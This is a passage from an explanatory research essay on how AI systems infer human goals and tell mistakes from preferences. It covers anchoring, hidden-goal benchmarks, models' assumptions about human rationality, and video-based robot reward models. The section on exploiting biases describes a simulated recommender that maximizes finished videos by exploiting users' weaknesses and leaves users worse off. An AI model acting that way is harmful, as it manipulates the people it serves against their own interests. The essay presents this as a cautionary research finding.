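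Armstrong relies most on the story around the act. He imagines three versions of the sale. In the original, the room is calm and the number is random. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyer beforehand, and Armstrong would bet that compliments raise the price. In the third, the remarks and the sale are both broadcast to the public. He calls the shift in price a bias in the original version, perfectly rational in the public one, and something in between when the insult is private. The price could move by the same amount each time, so his judgment depends on whether people are supposed to care about what moved it. Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly "a theory about what doesn't matter". Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, for example, because the time of day counts as a relevant difference.

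How we should interpret the bid can depend on what the buyer believed and intended. If the buyer took 60 for the shop's list price, bidding more was a sensible response to a false belief. If the buyer meant to type 20 and hit the wrong key, the number 60 did not influence the bid. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) similarly divides the errors of people and language models playing unfamiliar games into false beliefs about how a game works, failed plans, and unintended inputs. The researchers could check each error against the game's source code and what the player said while playing. They also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the purpose of each stretch of play, such as reaching a goal or testing a hunch. One of the researchers reviewed 30 of these labels and found all of them correct. This is encouraging, but players who think aloud reveal much more than a silent bidder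 does.

Armstrong wanted people to choose the important emotions and narratives and train a system to recognize them before letting it interpret what people say about their values. He expected this to be more stable than letting a system draw its own categories from a mass of human answers, which is closer to what pretraining does. A model can also learn to recognize a bias and still show it. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models for anchoring and seven other biases, and found behavior consistent with them in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of instances. So the number on the buyer's paper could also pull a model's own estimate of a fair bid toward it.

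### Tests with a known answer

People agree on how to judge the anchored bid, but there is no known correct answer to check that judgment against. Researchers can create problems with known answers by writing the goals themselves and then hiding some of them. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) did this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, using five standard planning domains with 100 problems in each. The domains involve a robot stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making sandwiches for children (Childsnack), delivering packages by truck (Driverlog), exploring a planet (Rovers), and taking images from orbit (Satellite). Each problem lists the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end, which are the goals.

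Every problem comes in two versions. The robot's version has the true starting facts but lacks one to five of the person's goals. The person's version has all the goals but adds two to four false starting facts, such as that a block is already in place. The person's plan works only if these false facts hold, and it is shorter than the plan the person would otherwise need. The language model receives the person's plan and both versions, minus the hidden goals, and must name all of the person's goals.

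The person therefore plans perfectly from false beliefs, and the model has enough information to identify which beliefs are false. The task is still hard because a plan has many results, and only some of them are goals. A block may end up on the table because the person wants it there or because it was in the way.

An answer counts as correct only if it includes every goal and adds no others. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found 75 percent of the hidden goals in Rovers and named the full set correctly in 52 percent of problems. In Satellite, it found 55 percent of the hidden goals but got only 12 percent of problems fully right. Gemma-4-26B got between 4 and 31 percent fully right, depending on the domain. Two other models, from the Mistral and Llama families, failed to finish most of their problems. All four are fairly small open models, so these results are weak evidence about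 the best systems of late 2026.

None of the models asked a clarifying question, but this is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it sounds, because both prompts required a final answer in a fixed format and didn't invite questions. In a further experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model that knew the goals answered in the person's place. The wording was otherwise identical. The table gives the percentage of finished problems that each model got fully right.

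| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking questions tripled Gemma's score in Blocksworld but lowered Qwen's score everywhere else. After asking, Qwen added goals the person did not have in 36 percent of its answers, up from 11 percent. The DeepSeek model's replies were also an odd substitute for a person's because they often listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes contained errors.

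*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* offers a rough baseline for plans without mistakes. The models chose from a list of about 14 candidate goals and could return several when they tied. GPT-OSS-20B included the right goal 67.3 percent of the time when given a tenth of the plan and 96.9 percent when given all of it. GPT-5.4 rose from 47.3 to 78.5 percent. GPT-4o stayed at about 44 percent however much of the plan it saw, which suggests that it relied on its prior and hardly used the actions. These scores are higher than those for hidden goals, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the person's false beliefs. A clean comparison would use the same plans with and without false beliefs.

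In ordinary work, an assistant has to guess the user's false belief as well as the goal. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a user whose Python program cannot find a package and who asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program runs in a different environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing. Ruan and colleagues judged about 47 percent of instructions in a sample of real coding sessions to be incomplete or incorrect. The coding agents recognized the problem and adapted in only 19.1 percent of those cases. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that a user's plausible but wrong explanation of a bug often misleads such agents.

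Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases around mistaken beliefs, covering software, education, culture and personal preferences. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked only to help with the software cases, its solutions scored 24 out of 100. The score rose to 39 when the prompt also told it to infer and use the user's beliefs and background, and ten turns of earlier conversation brought it to 68. Across all four areas, prompting the model to consider the user's beliefs gave an average score of 37, compared with 26 for prompting it to think step by step, so more reasoning in general does not explain the improvement. This suggests that the model can often work out what the user got wrong but does not reliably do so unprompted.

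Every one of the 390 cases contains a mistaken belief, so the test cannot detect whether a model also reports mistakes where there are none. In the real coding sessions, more than half of the instructions were fine, and an assistant that questioned all of them would be a nuisance. The main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the six models tested, although human graders agreed with its scores on 83 to 87 percent of a sample.

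Failed acts are also a standard test in developmental psychology. In a procedure from 1995, a child watches an adult try to do something and fail, and shows an understanding of the goal by completing the act. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue et al., 2026) adapts this procedure into multiple-choice stories. For 95.79 percent of the questions, two human annotators both chose the same answer as GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had generated most of the questions, so the agreement mainly shows that it can write simple stories with an obvious intention.

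Models may find it harder to judge unintended outcomes. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgments of responsibility matched human labels 62.82 percent of the time when the person had acted intentionally and 42.01 percent of the time when the person had not. However, the intentional and unintentional stories also differ in other ways, and Grok-4.3 showed a small difference in the opposite direction when judging blame.

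### Missing context

In all these tests, someone has decided what information the model gets. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, show how much that decision can matter. They used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice and either reports them or keeps quiet. When people explained the employee's conduct in their own words, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1 percent of Gemma 4 12B's answers did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, it was 7 percent or less.

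The model can evidently recognize spite, but it seldom suggests spite unless the text supplies a reason. People sometimes supply the reason themselves, from experience. Most records of behavior, such as a list of bids or a log of clicks, contain no reasons, so their interpretation depends heavily on what the interpreter assumes by default. A model that also overestimates how rational people are would probably interpret the $50 bid as enthusiasm for the keyboard.

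In a similar story about a physician, Wu and Shi compared the model's ratings of several motives with the strength of the corresponding signals inside the network. For self-interest and intent to harm, the two roughly matched. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were clearly higher than the signals when the physician reported a colleague. A model's stated judgment of a motive may therefore differ from what it has inferred.

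### Contested cases

Extra context helps less when people disagree about what it means. A smoker who wishes to quit has stated a goal and probably feels regret, both of which suggest that smoking is a mistake rather than a preference. But the same person may talk differently to a doctor than to a friend outside a bar, and the interpreter has to decide which statements to believe.

Procrastination adds a conflict between a person's judgments at different times. A student who puts off an essay may enjoy six evenings and regret them on the seventh. Letting the regret override the enjoyment is a normative assumption, even if most teachers would endorse it.

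People often have no feelings either way about their habits. Someone who drives toward the office on a Saturday, intending to go to the beach, has made a mistake. Someone who has bought the same coffee for twenty years may love it or may never have tried another. Armstrong notes that people tend to classify small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions that they could lose without changing who they are. They would therefore tend to see buying the coffee as a habit to correct if it stands alone, but as a real preference if it is part of something larger, such as loyalty to a local shop.

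In religious fasting, the cues conflict. A hungry person who has food and does not eat it shows bodily signs of wanting something and failing to get it. But the person's stated goals and the story around the act suggest a choice to fast, and the person would regret eating, not abstaining. An observer who thinks the religion is false could still object that the person is acting on a mistaken belief, like the buyer who took a random number for a list price. Answering this objection requires a view on whether the religion is true, or on whether fasting is worthwhile even if it is not. Armstrong accepts that different people and cultures would resolve such conflicts very differently. A language model also has to resolve them, and its answer may depend on which view is most common in its training text or on a hint in the prompt.

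Even anchoring has this problem to some extent. A reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that someone might enjoy being anchored and pay extra for it, as people do for other pleasures. The reader dismissed this possibility because people just don't care about that sort of thing, but that claim can't be derived from their behavior. Anchoring is easier to classify than fasting because far more people share the relevant assumption, though their agreement may not make the classification correct.

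### Descriptions that contain the verdict

A language model can seem better at telling mistakes from preferences than it is when the description of the behavior already contains the answer. "He slipped," "she overpaid" and "they gave in to temptation" all report an act together with the judgment that the person wanted something else. A model that reads "The buyer let a random number throw off the bid" and replies that the buyer made a mistake has only repeated the judgment in the sentence. Armstrong's chess prompts had a milder form of this flaw.

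Such judgments can enter a system unnoticed. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) suggest that programmers may add normative assumptions when they correct "obvious errors" or attach labels that seem obvious but express a value. Someone who labels the $50 bid "overpaid" supplies the assumption that the language model was supposed to provide.

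One check is to describe the same act in several ways. "The buyer wrote down 60 and bid $50" is neutral, whereas "The buyer splurged on a keyboard" suggests a preference. If the model's verdict changes with the wording, the narrator's opinion is probably influencing it. Wu and Shi's armchair sentence is a related safeguard because it shows that not every added sentence produces the effect.

A fair test would keep what the person said, including any loaded words, and make the rest of the description neutral. If the buyer says, "I got carried away," that is evidence of how the bid felt to them, and one of the few cues available. A narrator who says the buyer got carried away is already judging the bid a mistake.

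### How a system can exploit biases

An interpreter that confuses biases with preferences can do harm once a system acts on its output. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video's content, such as its genre and storyline, suits the user's preferences. Five more describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user finishes the video is

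P(finish) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video's content and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The two distances enter the formula in exactly the same way, so a recommender that only wants finished videos has no reason to tell preferences from weaknesses. For the user, they are very different. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else, and the tricks contribute nothing.

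In an example with invented numbers, a recommender chooses between two videos. The first suits the user's taste (Δ_R² = 0.05), but its tricks mostly don't work on this user (Δ_p² = 0.60). The user has a 52 percent chance of finishing it, and watching it is worth 5. The second suits the user's taste less well (Δ_R² = 0.30) but is full of tricks that work on this user (Δ_p² = 0.05). The recommender picks the second video, which the user has a 70 percent chance of finishing, even though watching it is worth −20.

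In the simulation, a recommender given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 percent of videos and left them with an average value of about −2.4. One that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish 46 percent, with an average value of about +3. Among the recommenders that maximized finished videos, one initially given only the preferences did the least harm, while one initially given only the weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as possible. As these two learned the rest from what users watched, their behavior converged on that of the recommender given both.

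Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that AI systems at every level of power and alignment should learn preferences labeled as preferences, and not biases labeled as biases. The simulation supports a narrower point: correctly separating mistakes from preferences makes it possible for a system to help the user, but doesn't ensure that it will. The helpful recommender can't determine what to serve without a label showing which five numbers are preferences. But the fully informed recommender would still exploit the user even with that label, because its goal is to get the user to finish videos.

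A pretrained language model may not be able to learn people's preferences without also learning how they make mistakes, because the same text, often the same sentence, describes both. If a model can be used to explain why a buyer's $50 bid was a case of anchoring, a seller can also use it to choose which number to show the next customer to get a higher bid.

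## How rational models take people to be

An interpreter can call the $50 keyboard bid a case of anchoring only if it expects an irrelevant number to sway buyers who want a low price. Any model that infers goals from behavior relies on expectations like this, which amount to an implicit planner. Researchers can measure this planner by telling a language model what people want, having it predict what those people will do, and comparing the predictions with actual behavior.

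### Predicting gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses choices between gambles to test how rational models assume people are. One such problem might offer $45 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $100. The usual benchmark for a rational choice is expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is $50, so the benchmark favors it. The paper uses 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people.

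Liu and colleagues asked five language models which option a person would choose. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value choice, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices correlated at 0.61. Larger models' predictions correlated more strongly with expected value (0.57 for Llama-3-8B and 0.80 for Llama-3-70B). Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated much less with expected value (0.28), but also less with people's choices (0.48). Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the same predictions for monkeys. These predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

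The set-up exaggerates the gap somewhat. In the main test, GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, A or B, as the expected-value rule does. The human data are percentages, which can't correlate perfectly with an all-or-nothing rule. When GPT-4o instead estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, its correlation with expected value fell to 0.85, still far above 0.48.

The prompt also described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which suggests an expected-value calculation. Under the prompt's rules, the person would get a tenth of the reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative. Someone who cared only about the bonus should then prefer an even chance of winning or losing $20, which gives an average bonus of $1, to a sure $5, which gives a bonus of 50 cents. The sure $5 has the higher expected value before the bonus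 is calculated, so the benchmark isn't always the rational choice even for a person who wants only money.

Liu and colleagues also fitted 18 psychological theories of choice to the predictions that GPT-4 Turbo made without step-by-step reasoning. Expected utility, which allows an extra dollar to matter less to someone who already has more, fitted much better than plain expected value. Prospect theory adds that people give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. This improved the fit only slightly, and the fitted distortion was close to zero. The best-fitting theory was a mixture in which people usually weigh probabilities accurately and occasionally ignore them. GPT-4 Turbo's implicit planner therefore allowed the value of an extra dollar to vary, but included almost none of the probability distortion that prospect theory describes.

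### Inferring preferences from choices

To test inverse inference, Liu and colleagues adapted a 2017 psychology experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of candies, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular candy. Choosing a red candy over a bag with a blue and a green one is strong evidence of liking red, but choosing it when nothing else is on offer is hardly any evidence. In a second version the items were electric shocks, and choosing one shock over two others together gives little evidence of which shock the person minds least. The language models compared the choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues built rankings from the results.

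With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's for the candies and 0.87 for the shocks. For the candies, a Bayesian calculation that assumes a Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1 correlated 0.98 with people's ranking and 0.95 with GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o thus resembled people closely in the inverse test but only moderately in the forward test. Both results can hold because the forward test compares the model with what people do, while the inverse test compares it with what people conclude about others. People make systematic errors in their own choices but tend to interpret other people's choices as competent. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. A model that assumes people are more rational than they are would therefore mispredict their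 choices but agree with how they interpret the choices of others.

This explanation has a gap because Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in the 9,831 gambles, so their data can't show whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality by more or less than an ordinary person would. The candy test is also easy for a rational planner, since a person picking a favorite candy has little opportunity to go wrong. A model's inferences can also correlate with those of other observers without matching what the choosers liked.

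Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate how rational people are because the models learn from published text. Writers and editors remove fallacies and mistakes from books, articles and blog posts before publication, so the text shows people reasoning better than they usually do.

### What a sure $45 reveals

Suppose someone takes a sure $45 over a 50 percent chance of $100. An interpreter who assumes that people strictly maximize expected value can only explain this choice as a random mistake. Two other interpretations explain it better.

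On one reading, the person handles probabilities correctly but values x dollars at x^a, where a below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less. The person then prefers the sure amount if

45^a > 0.5 × 100^a

which holds when a is below ln 0.5 / ln 0.45, or about 0.87. This is risk aversion. It belongs to the reward function, and the person has made no mistake.

On the other reading, the person values every dollar equally but treats a probability of one half as if it were about 0.42, a standard estimate in prospect theory. The gamble then seems worth about $42, so the person prefers the $45. Here the distortion is in the planner, and the choice is a mistake that costs the person $5 on average.

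Offering the same gamble against other sure amounts may not distinguish the two people. If a is 0.8, the risk-averse person also values the gamble at $42, because 100 × 0.5^(1/0.8) is about 42. Both people would then choose $43 over the gamble and the gamble over $41. But an assistant choosing on their behalf should take the $45 for the risk-averse person, who values the gamble at only $42, and the gamble for the other person, who would get $5 less on average from the sure amount.

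Different gambles would separate these two readings. A 1 percent chance of $100 is worth about 32 cents to the risk-averse person and about $5.50 to the other, based on the curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992. Someone who pays $3 for such a ticket is therefore unlikely to be the first person. As before, this inference works only if the interpreter has already ruled out other readings, such as that the buyer enjoys hoping to win.

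An interpreter with GPT-4 Turbo's fitted planner, which treats the value of money as nonlinear and weights probabilities almost linearly, would tend to explain people's choices by risk aversion. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because their inverse task used candies and shocks rather than gambles.

The error can be large in systems that use a language model's predictions as likelihoods, like the block-building robot described earlier. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a person is equally likely to have the goal of earning as much as possible on average or the goal of avoiding uncertainty. People with the second goal take the $45 in 95 percent of cases. Real people with the first goal take it in 60 percent of cases, because they underweight the probability of winning. Seeing someone take the $45 once should therefore move the odds to 95:60, or about 1.6 to 1, in favor of avoiding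 uncertainty. If the language model predicts that people with the first goal take the $45 in only 5 percent of cases, the odds become 19 to 1. When a planner underestimates how often people make mistakes, the system wrongly attributes some of those mistakes to the reward function.

### What newer models choose for themselves

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Much of the later research measures what a model chooses when the decision is its own. A model could choose rationally and still expect people not to, so its own choices are weak evidence about its expectations of people. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, though, the two were similar. When GPT-4o chose between gambles itself, reasoning step by step, its choices correlated 0.93 with expected value, almost the same correlation as for its predictions about people.

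The broadest study of models' own choices across generations is *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. They found opposite trends for preferences and beliefs. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences, such as whether a choice changes when the same payoffs appear as losses instead of gains. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Newer and larger models were also more often right on the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

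Bini and colleagues came closest to asking the models what people are like when they told them to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. This lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by about 4 percentage points and had no significant effect on the answers about beliefs. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the trend it found toward human-like preferences doesn't cover most of today's reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

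In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with that agent's, but the study used just three basic pairs of gambles, picked to bring out human departures from expected value. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models were more rational with thinking switched on, and that they then valued gains almost linearly.

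However, not every model is neutral about risk. In a task with colored boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models were more risk-averse than people and others, including Claude and DeepSeek models, were more risk-seeking. If a model's own habits do shape its expectations of people, two models could make opposite errors about the person who took the $45.

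### Guessing what other players will do

In strategic games, a model's own move can also show how it expects people to play, because its best move depends on theirs. In the guessing game that economists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as half, wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick about 25. If the others have worked this out too, 12 or 13 is better. Repeating this reasoning leads to everyone picking 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number.

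In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play against groups of people from classic experiments, with each group described in the prompt. In the experiment where the target was half the average number picked, the students had picked 27.05 on average. The models' averages ranged from 2.00 for Llama 4 Maverick to 20.42 for GPT-4o. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* goes further, saying that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

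The results only partly support the stronger statement. If the students average 27, the winning number is about 13, and Claude Sonnet 4's average guess of 12.72 was almost exactly right. GPT-4o's 20.42 would be right if the students averaged about 41, so it underestimated the students' reasoning. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 9.17, and Llama guessed clearly too low. In the version with two thirds of the average, all five models guessed below the winning number of about 24, but the two GPT models missed by only about 2.

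The students' guesses would have been right only if the others had averaged about 54. They seem to have underestimated one another's rationality, so people's tendency to overestimate it in gambles does not extend to every kind of decision.

A guess is also imperfect evidence of how a model expects people to play. The prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which ties its view of them to its view of itself. In a two-player game where the target is two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. The models still averaged between 19 and 26 against economics undergraduates, which shows that they failed to analyze the game, whatever they expected of the students. They did adjust sensibly to the descriptions of their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 5 against people with high scores on a test of reflective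 thinking and 21 against people with low scores.

Results from other games suggest that "too rational" is too simple a description. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of models with people and found that models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. A model that predicts strangers will be as fair as it is would make different errors from one that predicts they will calculate perfectly. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a limited force among several battlefields and try to outnumber their opponent on as many as possible. In tournaments of this game reported in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people beat language models, which used simpler and more stereotyped strategies.

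### Predictions about people in 2026

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models more directly. The benchmark was first posted in June 2026 and now includes models released that July. It draws partly on records of thousands of people playing economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger or contributing to a shared pot. In one test, a model makes its own first move in each game. In a second, it describes how a population's first moves would be distributed. In a third, it is given a person's earlier rounds and predicts their next move.

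The table gives the average errors for five of the 20 models on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two columns measure the distance between two distributions, and the last measures how far a prediction was from the person's actual move.

| Model | Own first moves, compared with people's | Description of people's first moves | Prediction of a person's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 18.1 |
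| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0 | 9.7 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 19.4 |

All five models described people's behavior far more accurately than they matched it in their own choices. This is partly because a model tends to repeat the same move while people vary, but the gap still shows that a model's own choices can be a misleading guide to how well it can describe people.

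Newer models described populations somewhat better than their predecessors. For individuals, Claude improved between versions, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-4.1, which came out more than a year earlier. Most of that decline came from the shared pot game, in which a purely selfish player contributes nothing, and a game in which an investor entrusts money to someone who may keep it. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were about 36 points in both games, compared with 18 and 21 for GPT-4.1. These figures don't show the direction of the errors, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have expected people to be more selfish or more generous than they were.

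Leading general-purpose models also predicted too little variety. Across nine tasks, the spread of their predictions was only 53 to 70 percent of the spread among people. Centaur-70B, a model trained further on psychology experiments, reached 93 percent but was much worse at predicting individuals. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) reports the same narrowness in a November comparison on two survey questions about consumer spending. Seven of nine language models matched people's answers less well than a uniform guess would have. In reward inference, a planner that is too narrow causes a similar problem to one that is too rational. If a model predicts that nearly everyone with ordinary goals will contribute half their money to the pot, the inference will attribute unusual goals to someone who contributes a tenth, when that person may just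 have misunderstood the rules.

Newer models therefore describe groups of people more accurately, at least in these games, but they aren't consistently better at predicting a particular person. Whether they still overestimate people's rationality is unsettled, because none of this later work repeats Liu and colleagues' forward test on current models. The best descriptions came from asking a model about the whole population, whereas an interpreter normally has to explain one person's behavior. A system could ask for the population's distribution first and use it as an explicit planner. For the person who took the $45, it could then estimate roughly how common that choice is, but it couldn't work out from the percentage alone how many of the people who made that choice were risk-averse and how many had misjudged the odds.

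## Reward priors learned from human video

Video shows what people did and how the scene changed, but unlike the text that language models learn from, it usually has no commentary on what people wanted or where they went wrong. A system that learns a reward function from video therefore needs another way to infer their goals. A common one is to assume that they wanted the outcome shown at the end.

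### From clips to a reward

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) built a training method on this assumption in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They wanted one reward function that would work for many robot tasks, given only a picture of the desired result. They trained only on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of people doing everyday things, and used no robot data. Their version of the dataset contained about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each.

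Value-Implicit Pre-training, or VIP, takes a clip and picks a random stretch of it. The last frame of the stretch becomes the goal. Every earlier frame earns a reward of −1 and the goal frame earns 0, so the best course is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. A frame that is K steps from the goal then has the value

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(K−1))

where γ, set to 0.98, makes distant steps count slightly less. Ten steps before the end, the value is about −9.1, and fifty steps before the end it is about −31.8. The value is therefore a discounted count of the steps that remain.

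A neural network learns to estimate these values from the pictures. It turns each frame into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the frame as a point in space. The distance d(o) between frame o and the goal frame serves as the value, with a minus sign. Training minimizes

(1 − γ) d(o_first) + log E exp(1 + γ d(o_next) − d(o))

The first term pulls the first frame of the stretch toward the last. The second averages over pairs of neighboring frames and grows when the earlier frame is not about one step farther from the goal than the later one. Together they tend to arrange the frames along a smooth path toward the goal. The formula contains no actions, so the method needs no record of how people moved their hands, and it needs no labels.

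To use the trained network, someone gives the robot a photograph of the desired result, such as a closed drawer. The reward for each step is the amount by which it reduces the distance to that photograph:

R = d(o_t) − d(o_t+1)

A movement that brings the distance from 8 to 7 earns 1, and moving back costs 1.

The VIP reward also helped real robots learn by imitation. Ma and colleagues recorded 20 to 30 attempts at each of four tasks: closing a drawer, pushing a bottle, putting a toy melon on a plate and folding a towel. A robot that gave every recorded step equal weight when imitating them succeeded in 10 to 50 percent of trials, depending on the task. When it gave more weight to steps with a high VIP reward, it succeeded in 60 to 100 percent. Each task had only ten trials, but both versions used the same visual network, so the reward explains the difference.

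### What VIP assumes about people

VIP fixes both parts of the decomposition before training on any video. The reward function is to reach the last frame, and the planner takes nearly the shortest route there. Ma and colleagues describe the human videos as "near-optimal for goal-reaching", but they also write that VIP makes no assumption about the quality of the videos. The second statement is true in that the algorithm runs on any footage, but its distances only work as a reward if the people filmed were heading for where they ended up. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists VIP among methods that often assume later states are closer to completion.

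The assumption resembles the greedy decomposition, in which people want exactly what they do. VIP is less extreme because it assumes people want the result, but not every movement on the way. It also fits one network to all 72,000 clips, so an occasional spill should make little difference if people who hold a cup over a table usually put it down there. Regular errors will not average out. A clip that ends with someone lighting a cigarette counts as evidence that a lit cigarette is a goal, even if the smoker wants to quit.

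The random end points cause another difficulty, since the last frame may show someone halfway through a task or looking for a spoon. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a random snippet may not show a complete task. They also point out that VIP's distance is the same in both directions, which treats every change as being as easy to undo as to make. For example, the distance from a whole cup to a broken one is the same as the distance back, even though a person who breaks a cup can't make it whole again.

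### A dropped cup

Suppose someone is carrying a cup from a counter to a table. After 10 seconds, the cup slips and lands on the carpet. The person picks it up at 14 seconds and puts it on the table at 20 seconds.

The simplest way to label this video automatically is to divide elapsed time by total time. The label is 0.5 when the cup slips and 0.7 when the person has picked it up again. Dropping and retrieving the cup therefore raises the label by 0.2, as much as four seconds of successful carrying. Time order is a useful signal on successful demonstrations, as *EgoTSR++* (2026) notes, but real attempts include failures, interruptions and actions that achieve nothing.

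VIP's training contains a less direct version of the same error. In a stretch that ends with the cup on the table, the frame at 12 seconds, with the cup on the floor, counts as closer to the goal than the frame at 10 seconds. In a stretch that ends at 12 seconds, the cup on the floor is itself the goal. But once trained, VIP scores new videos by how the frames look, without using their timing. It could still score the cup on the floor as a setback if, in the rest of its training data, cups on floors rarely end up on tables soon afterward.

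*UR-VC* (2026) reports a real case in which a robot's grip on a cloth slips and the wrinkles return. The time label keeps rising, while an estimate corrected for the visible state of the cloth falls. Across the test set, the corrected estimate had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, yet at 13.4 percent of frames it indicated that progress was about to fall. A near-perfect overall correlation with elapsed time therefore doesn't show whether a reward model detects setbacks.

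### How current reward models fare

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest test of current models. It reviews 114 methods, including VIP, and tests 27 models that score a robot's behavior on a given task. VIP was not among the 27, which were 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose models that accept images and text, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

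The benchmark RRM-Bench-1K has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the mistakes arose naturally. For each task, the researchers listed the conditions that earn credit, and annotators marked when the robot met or undid each one. The resulting score measures the state of the task, so it falls when the robot reverses earlier progress.

Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate success from things that usually accompany it:

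- In Action–Effect, the robot makes the right motions without the result, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- In Semantic/Ordered Constraint, it handles objects competently but chooses the wrong object or destination, or skips a required step.
- In Persistence/Reversal, it achieves something and then loses it, as when it puts a book on a shelf and later knocks the shelf over.
- In Visibility, the camera does not show the part of the scene that matters.

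Researchers commonly test reward models by checking whether scores rise with time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and outputs only elapsed time. It scored a perfect 1.000 on this measure, higher than any evaluator, but never detected a setback. The table compares results on this measure with performance on about 1,700 one-second steps in which the task state got worse.

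| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0% | none reported |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |
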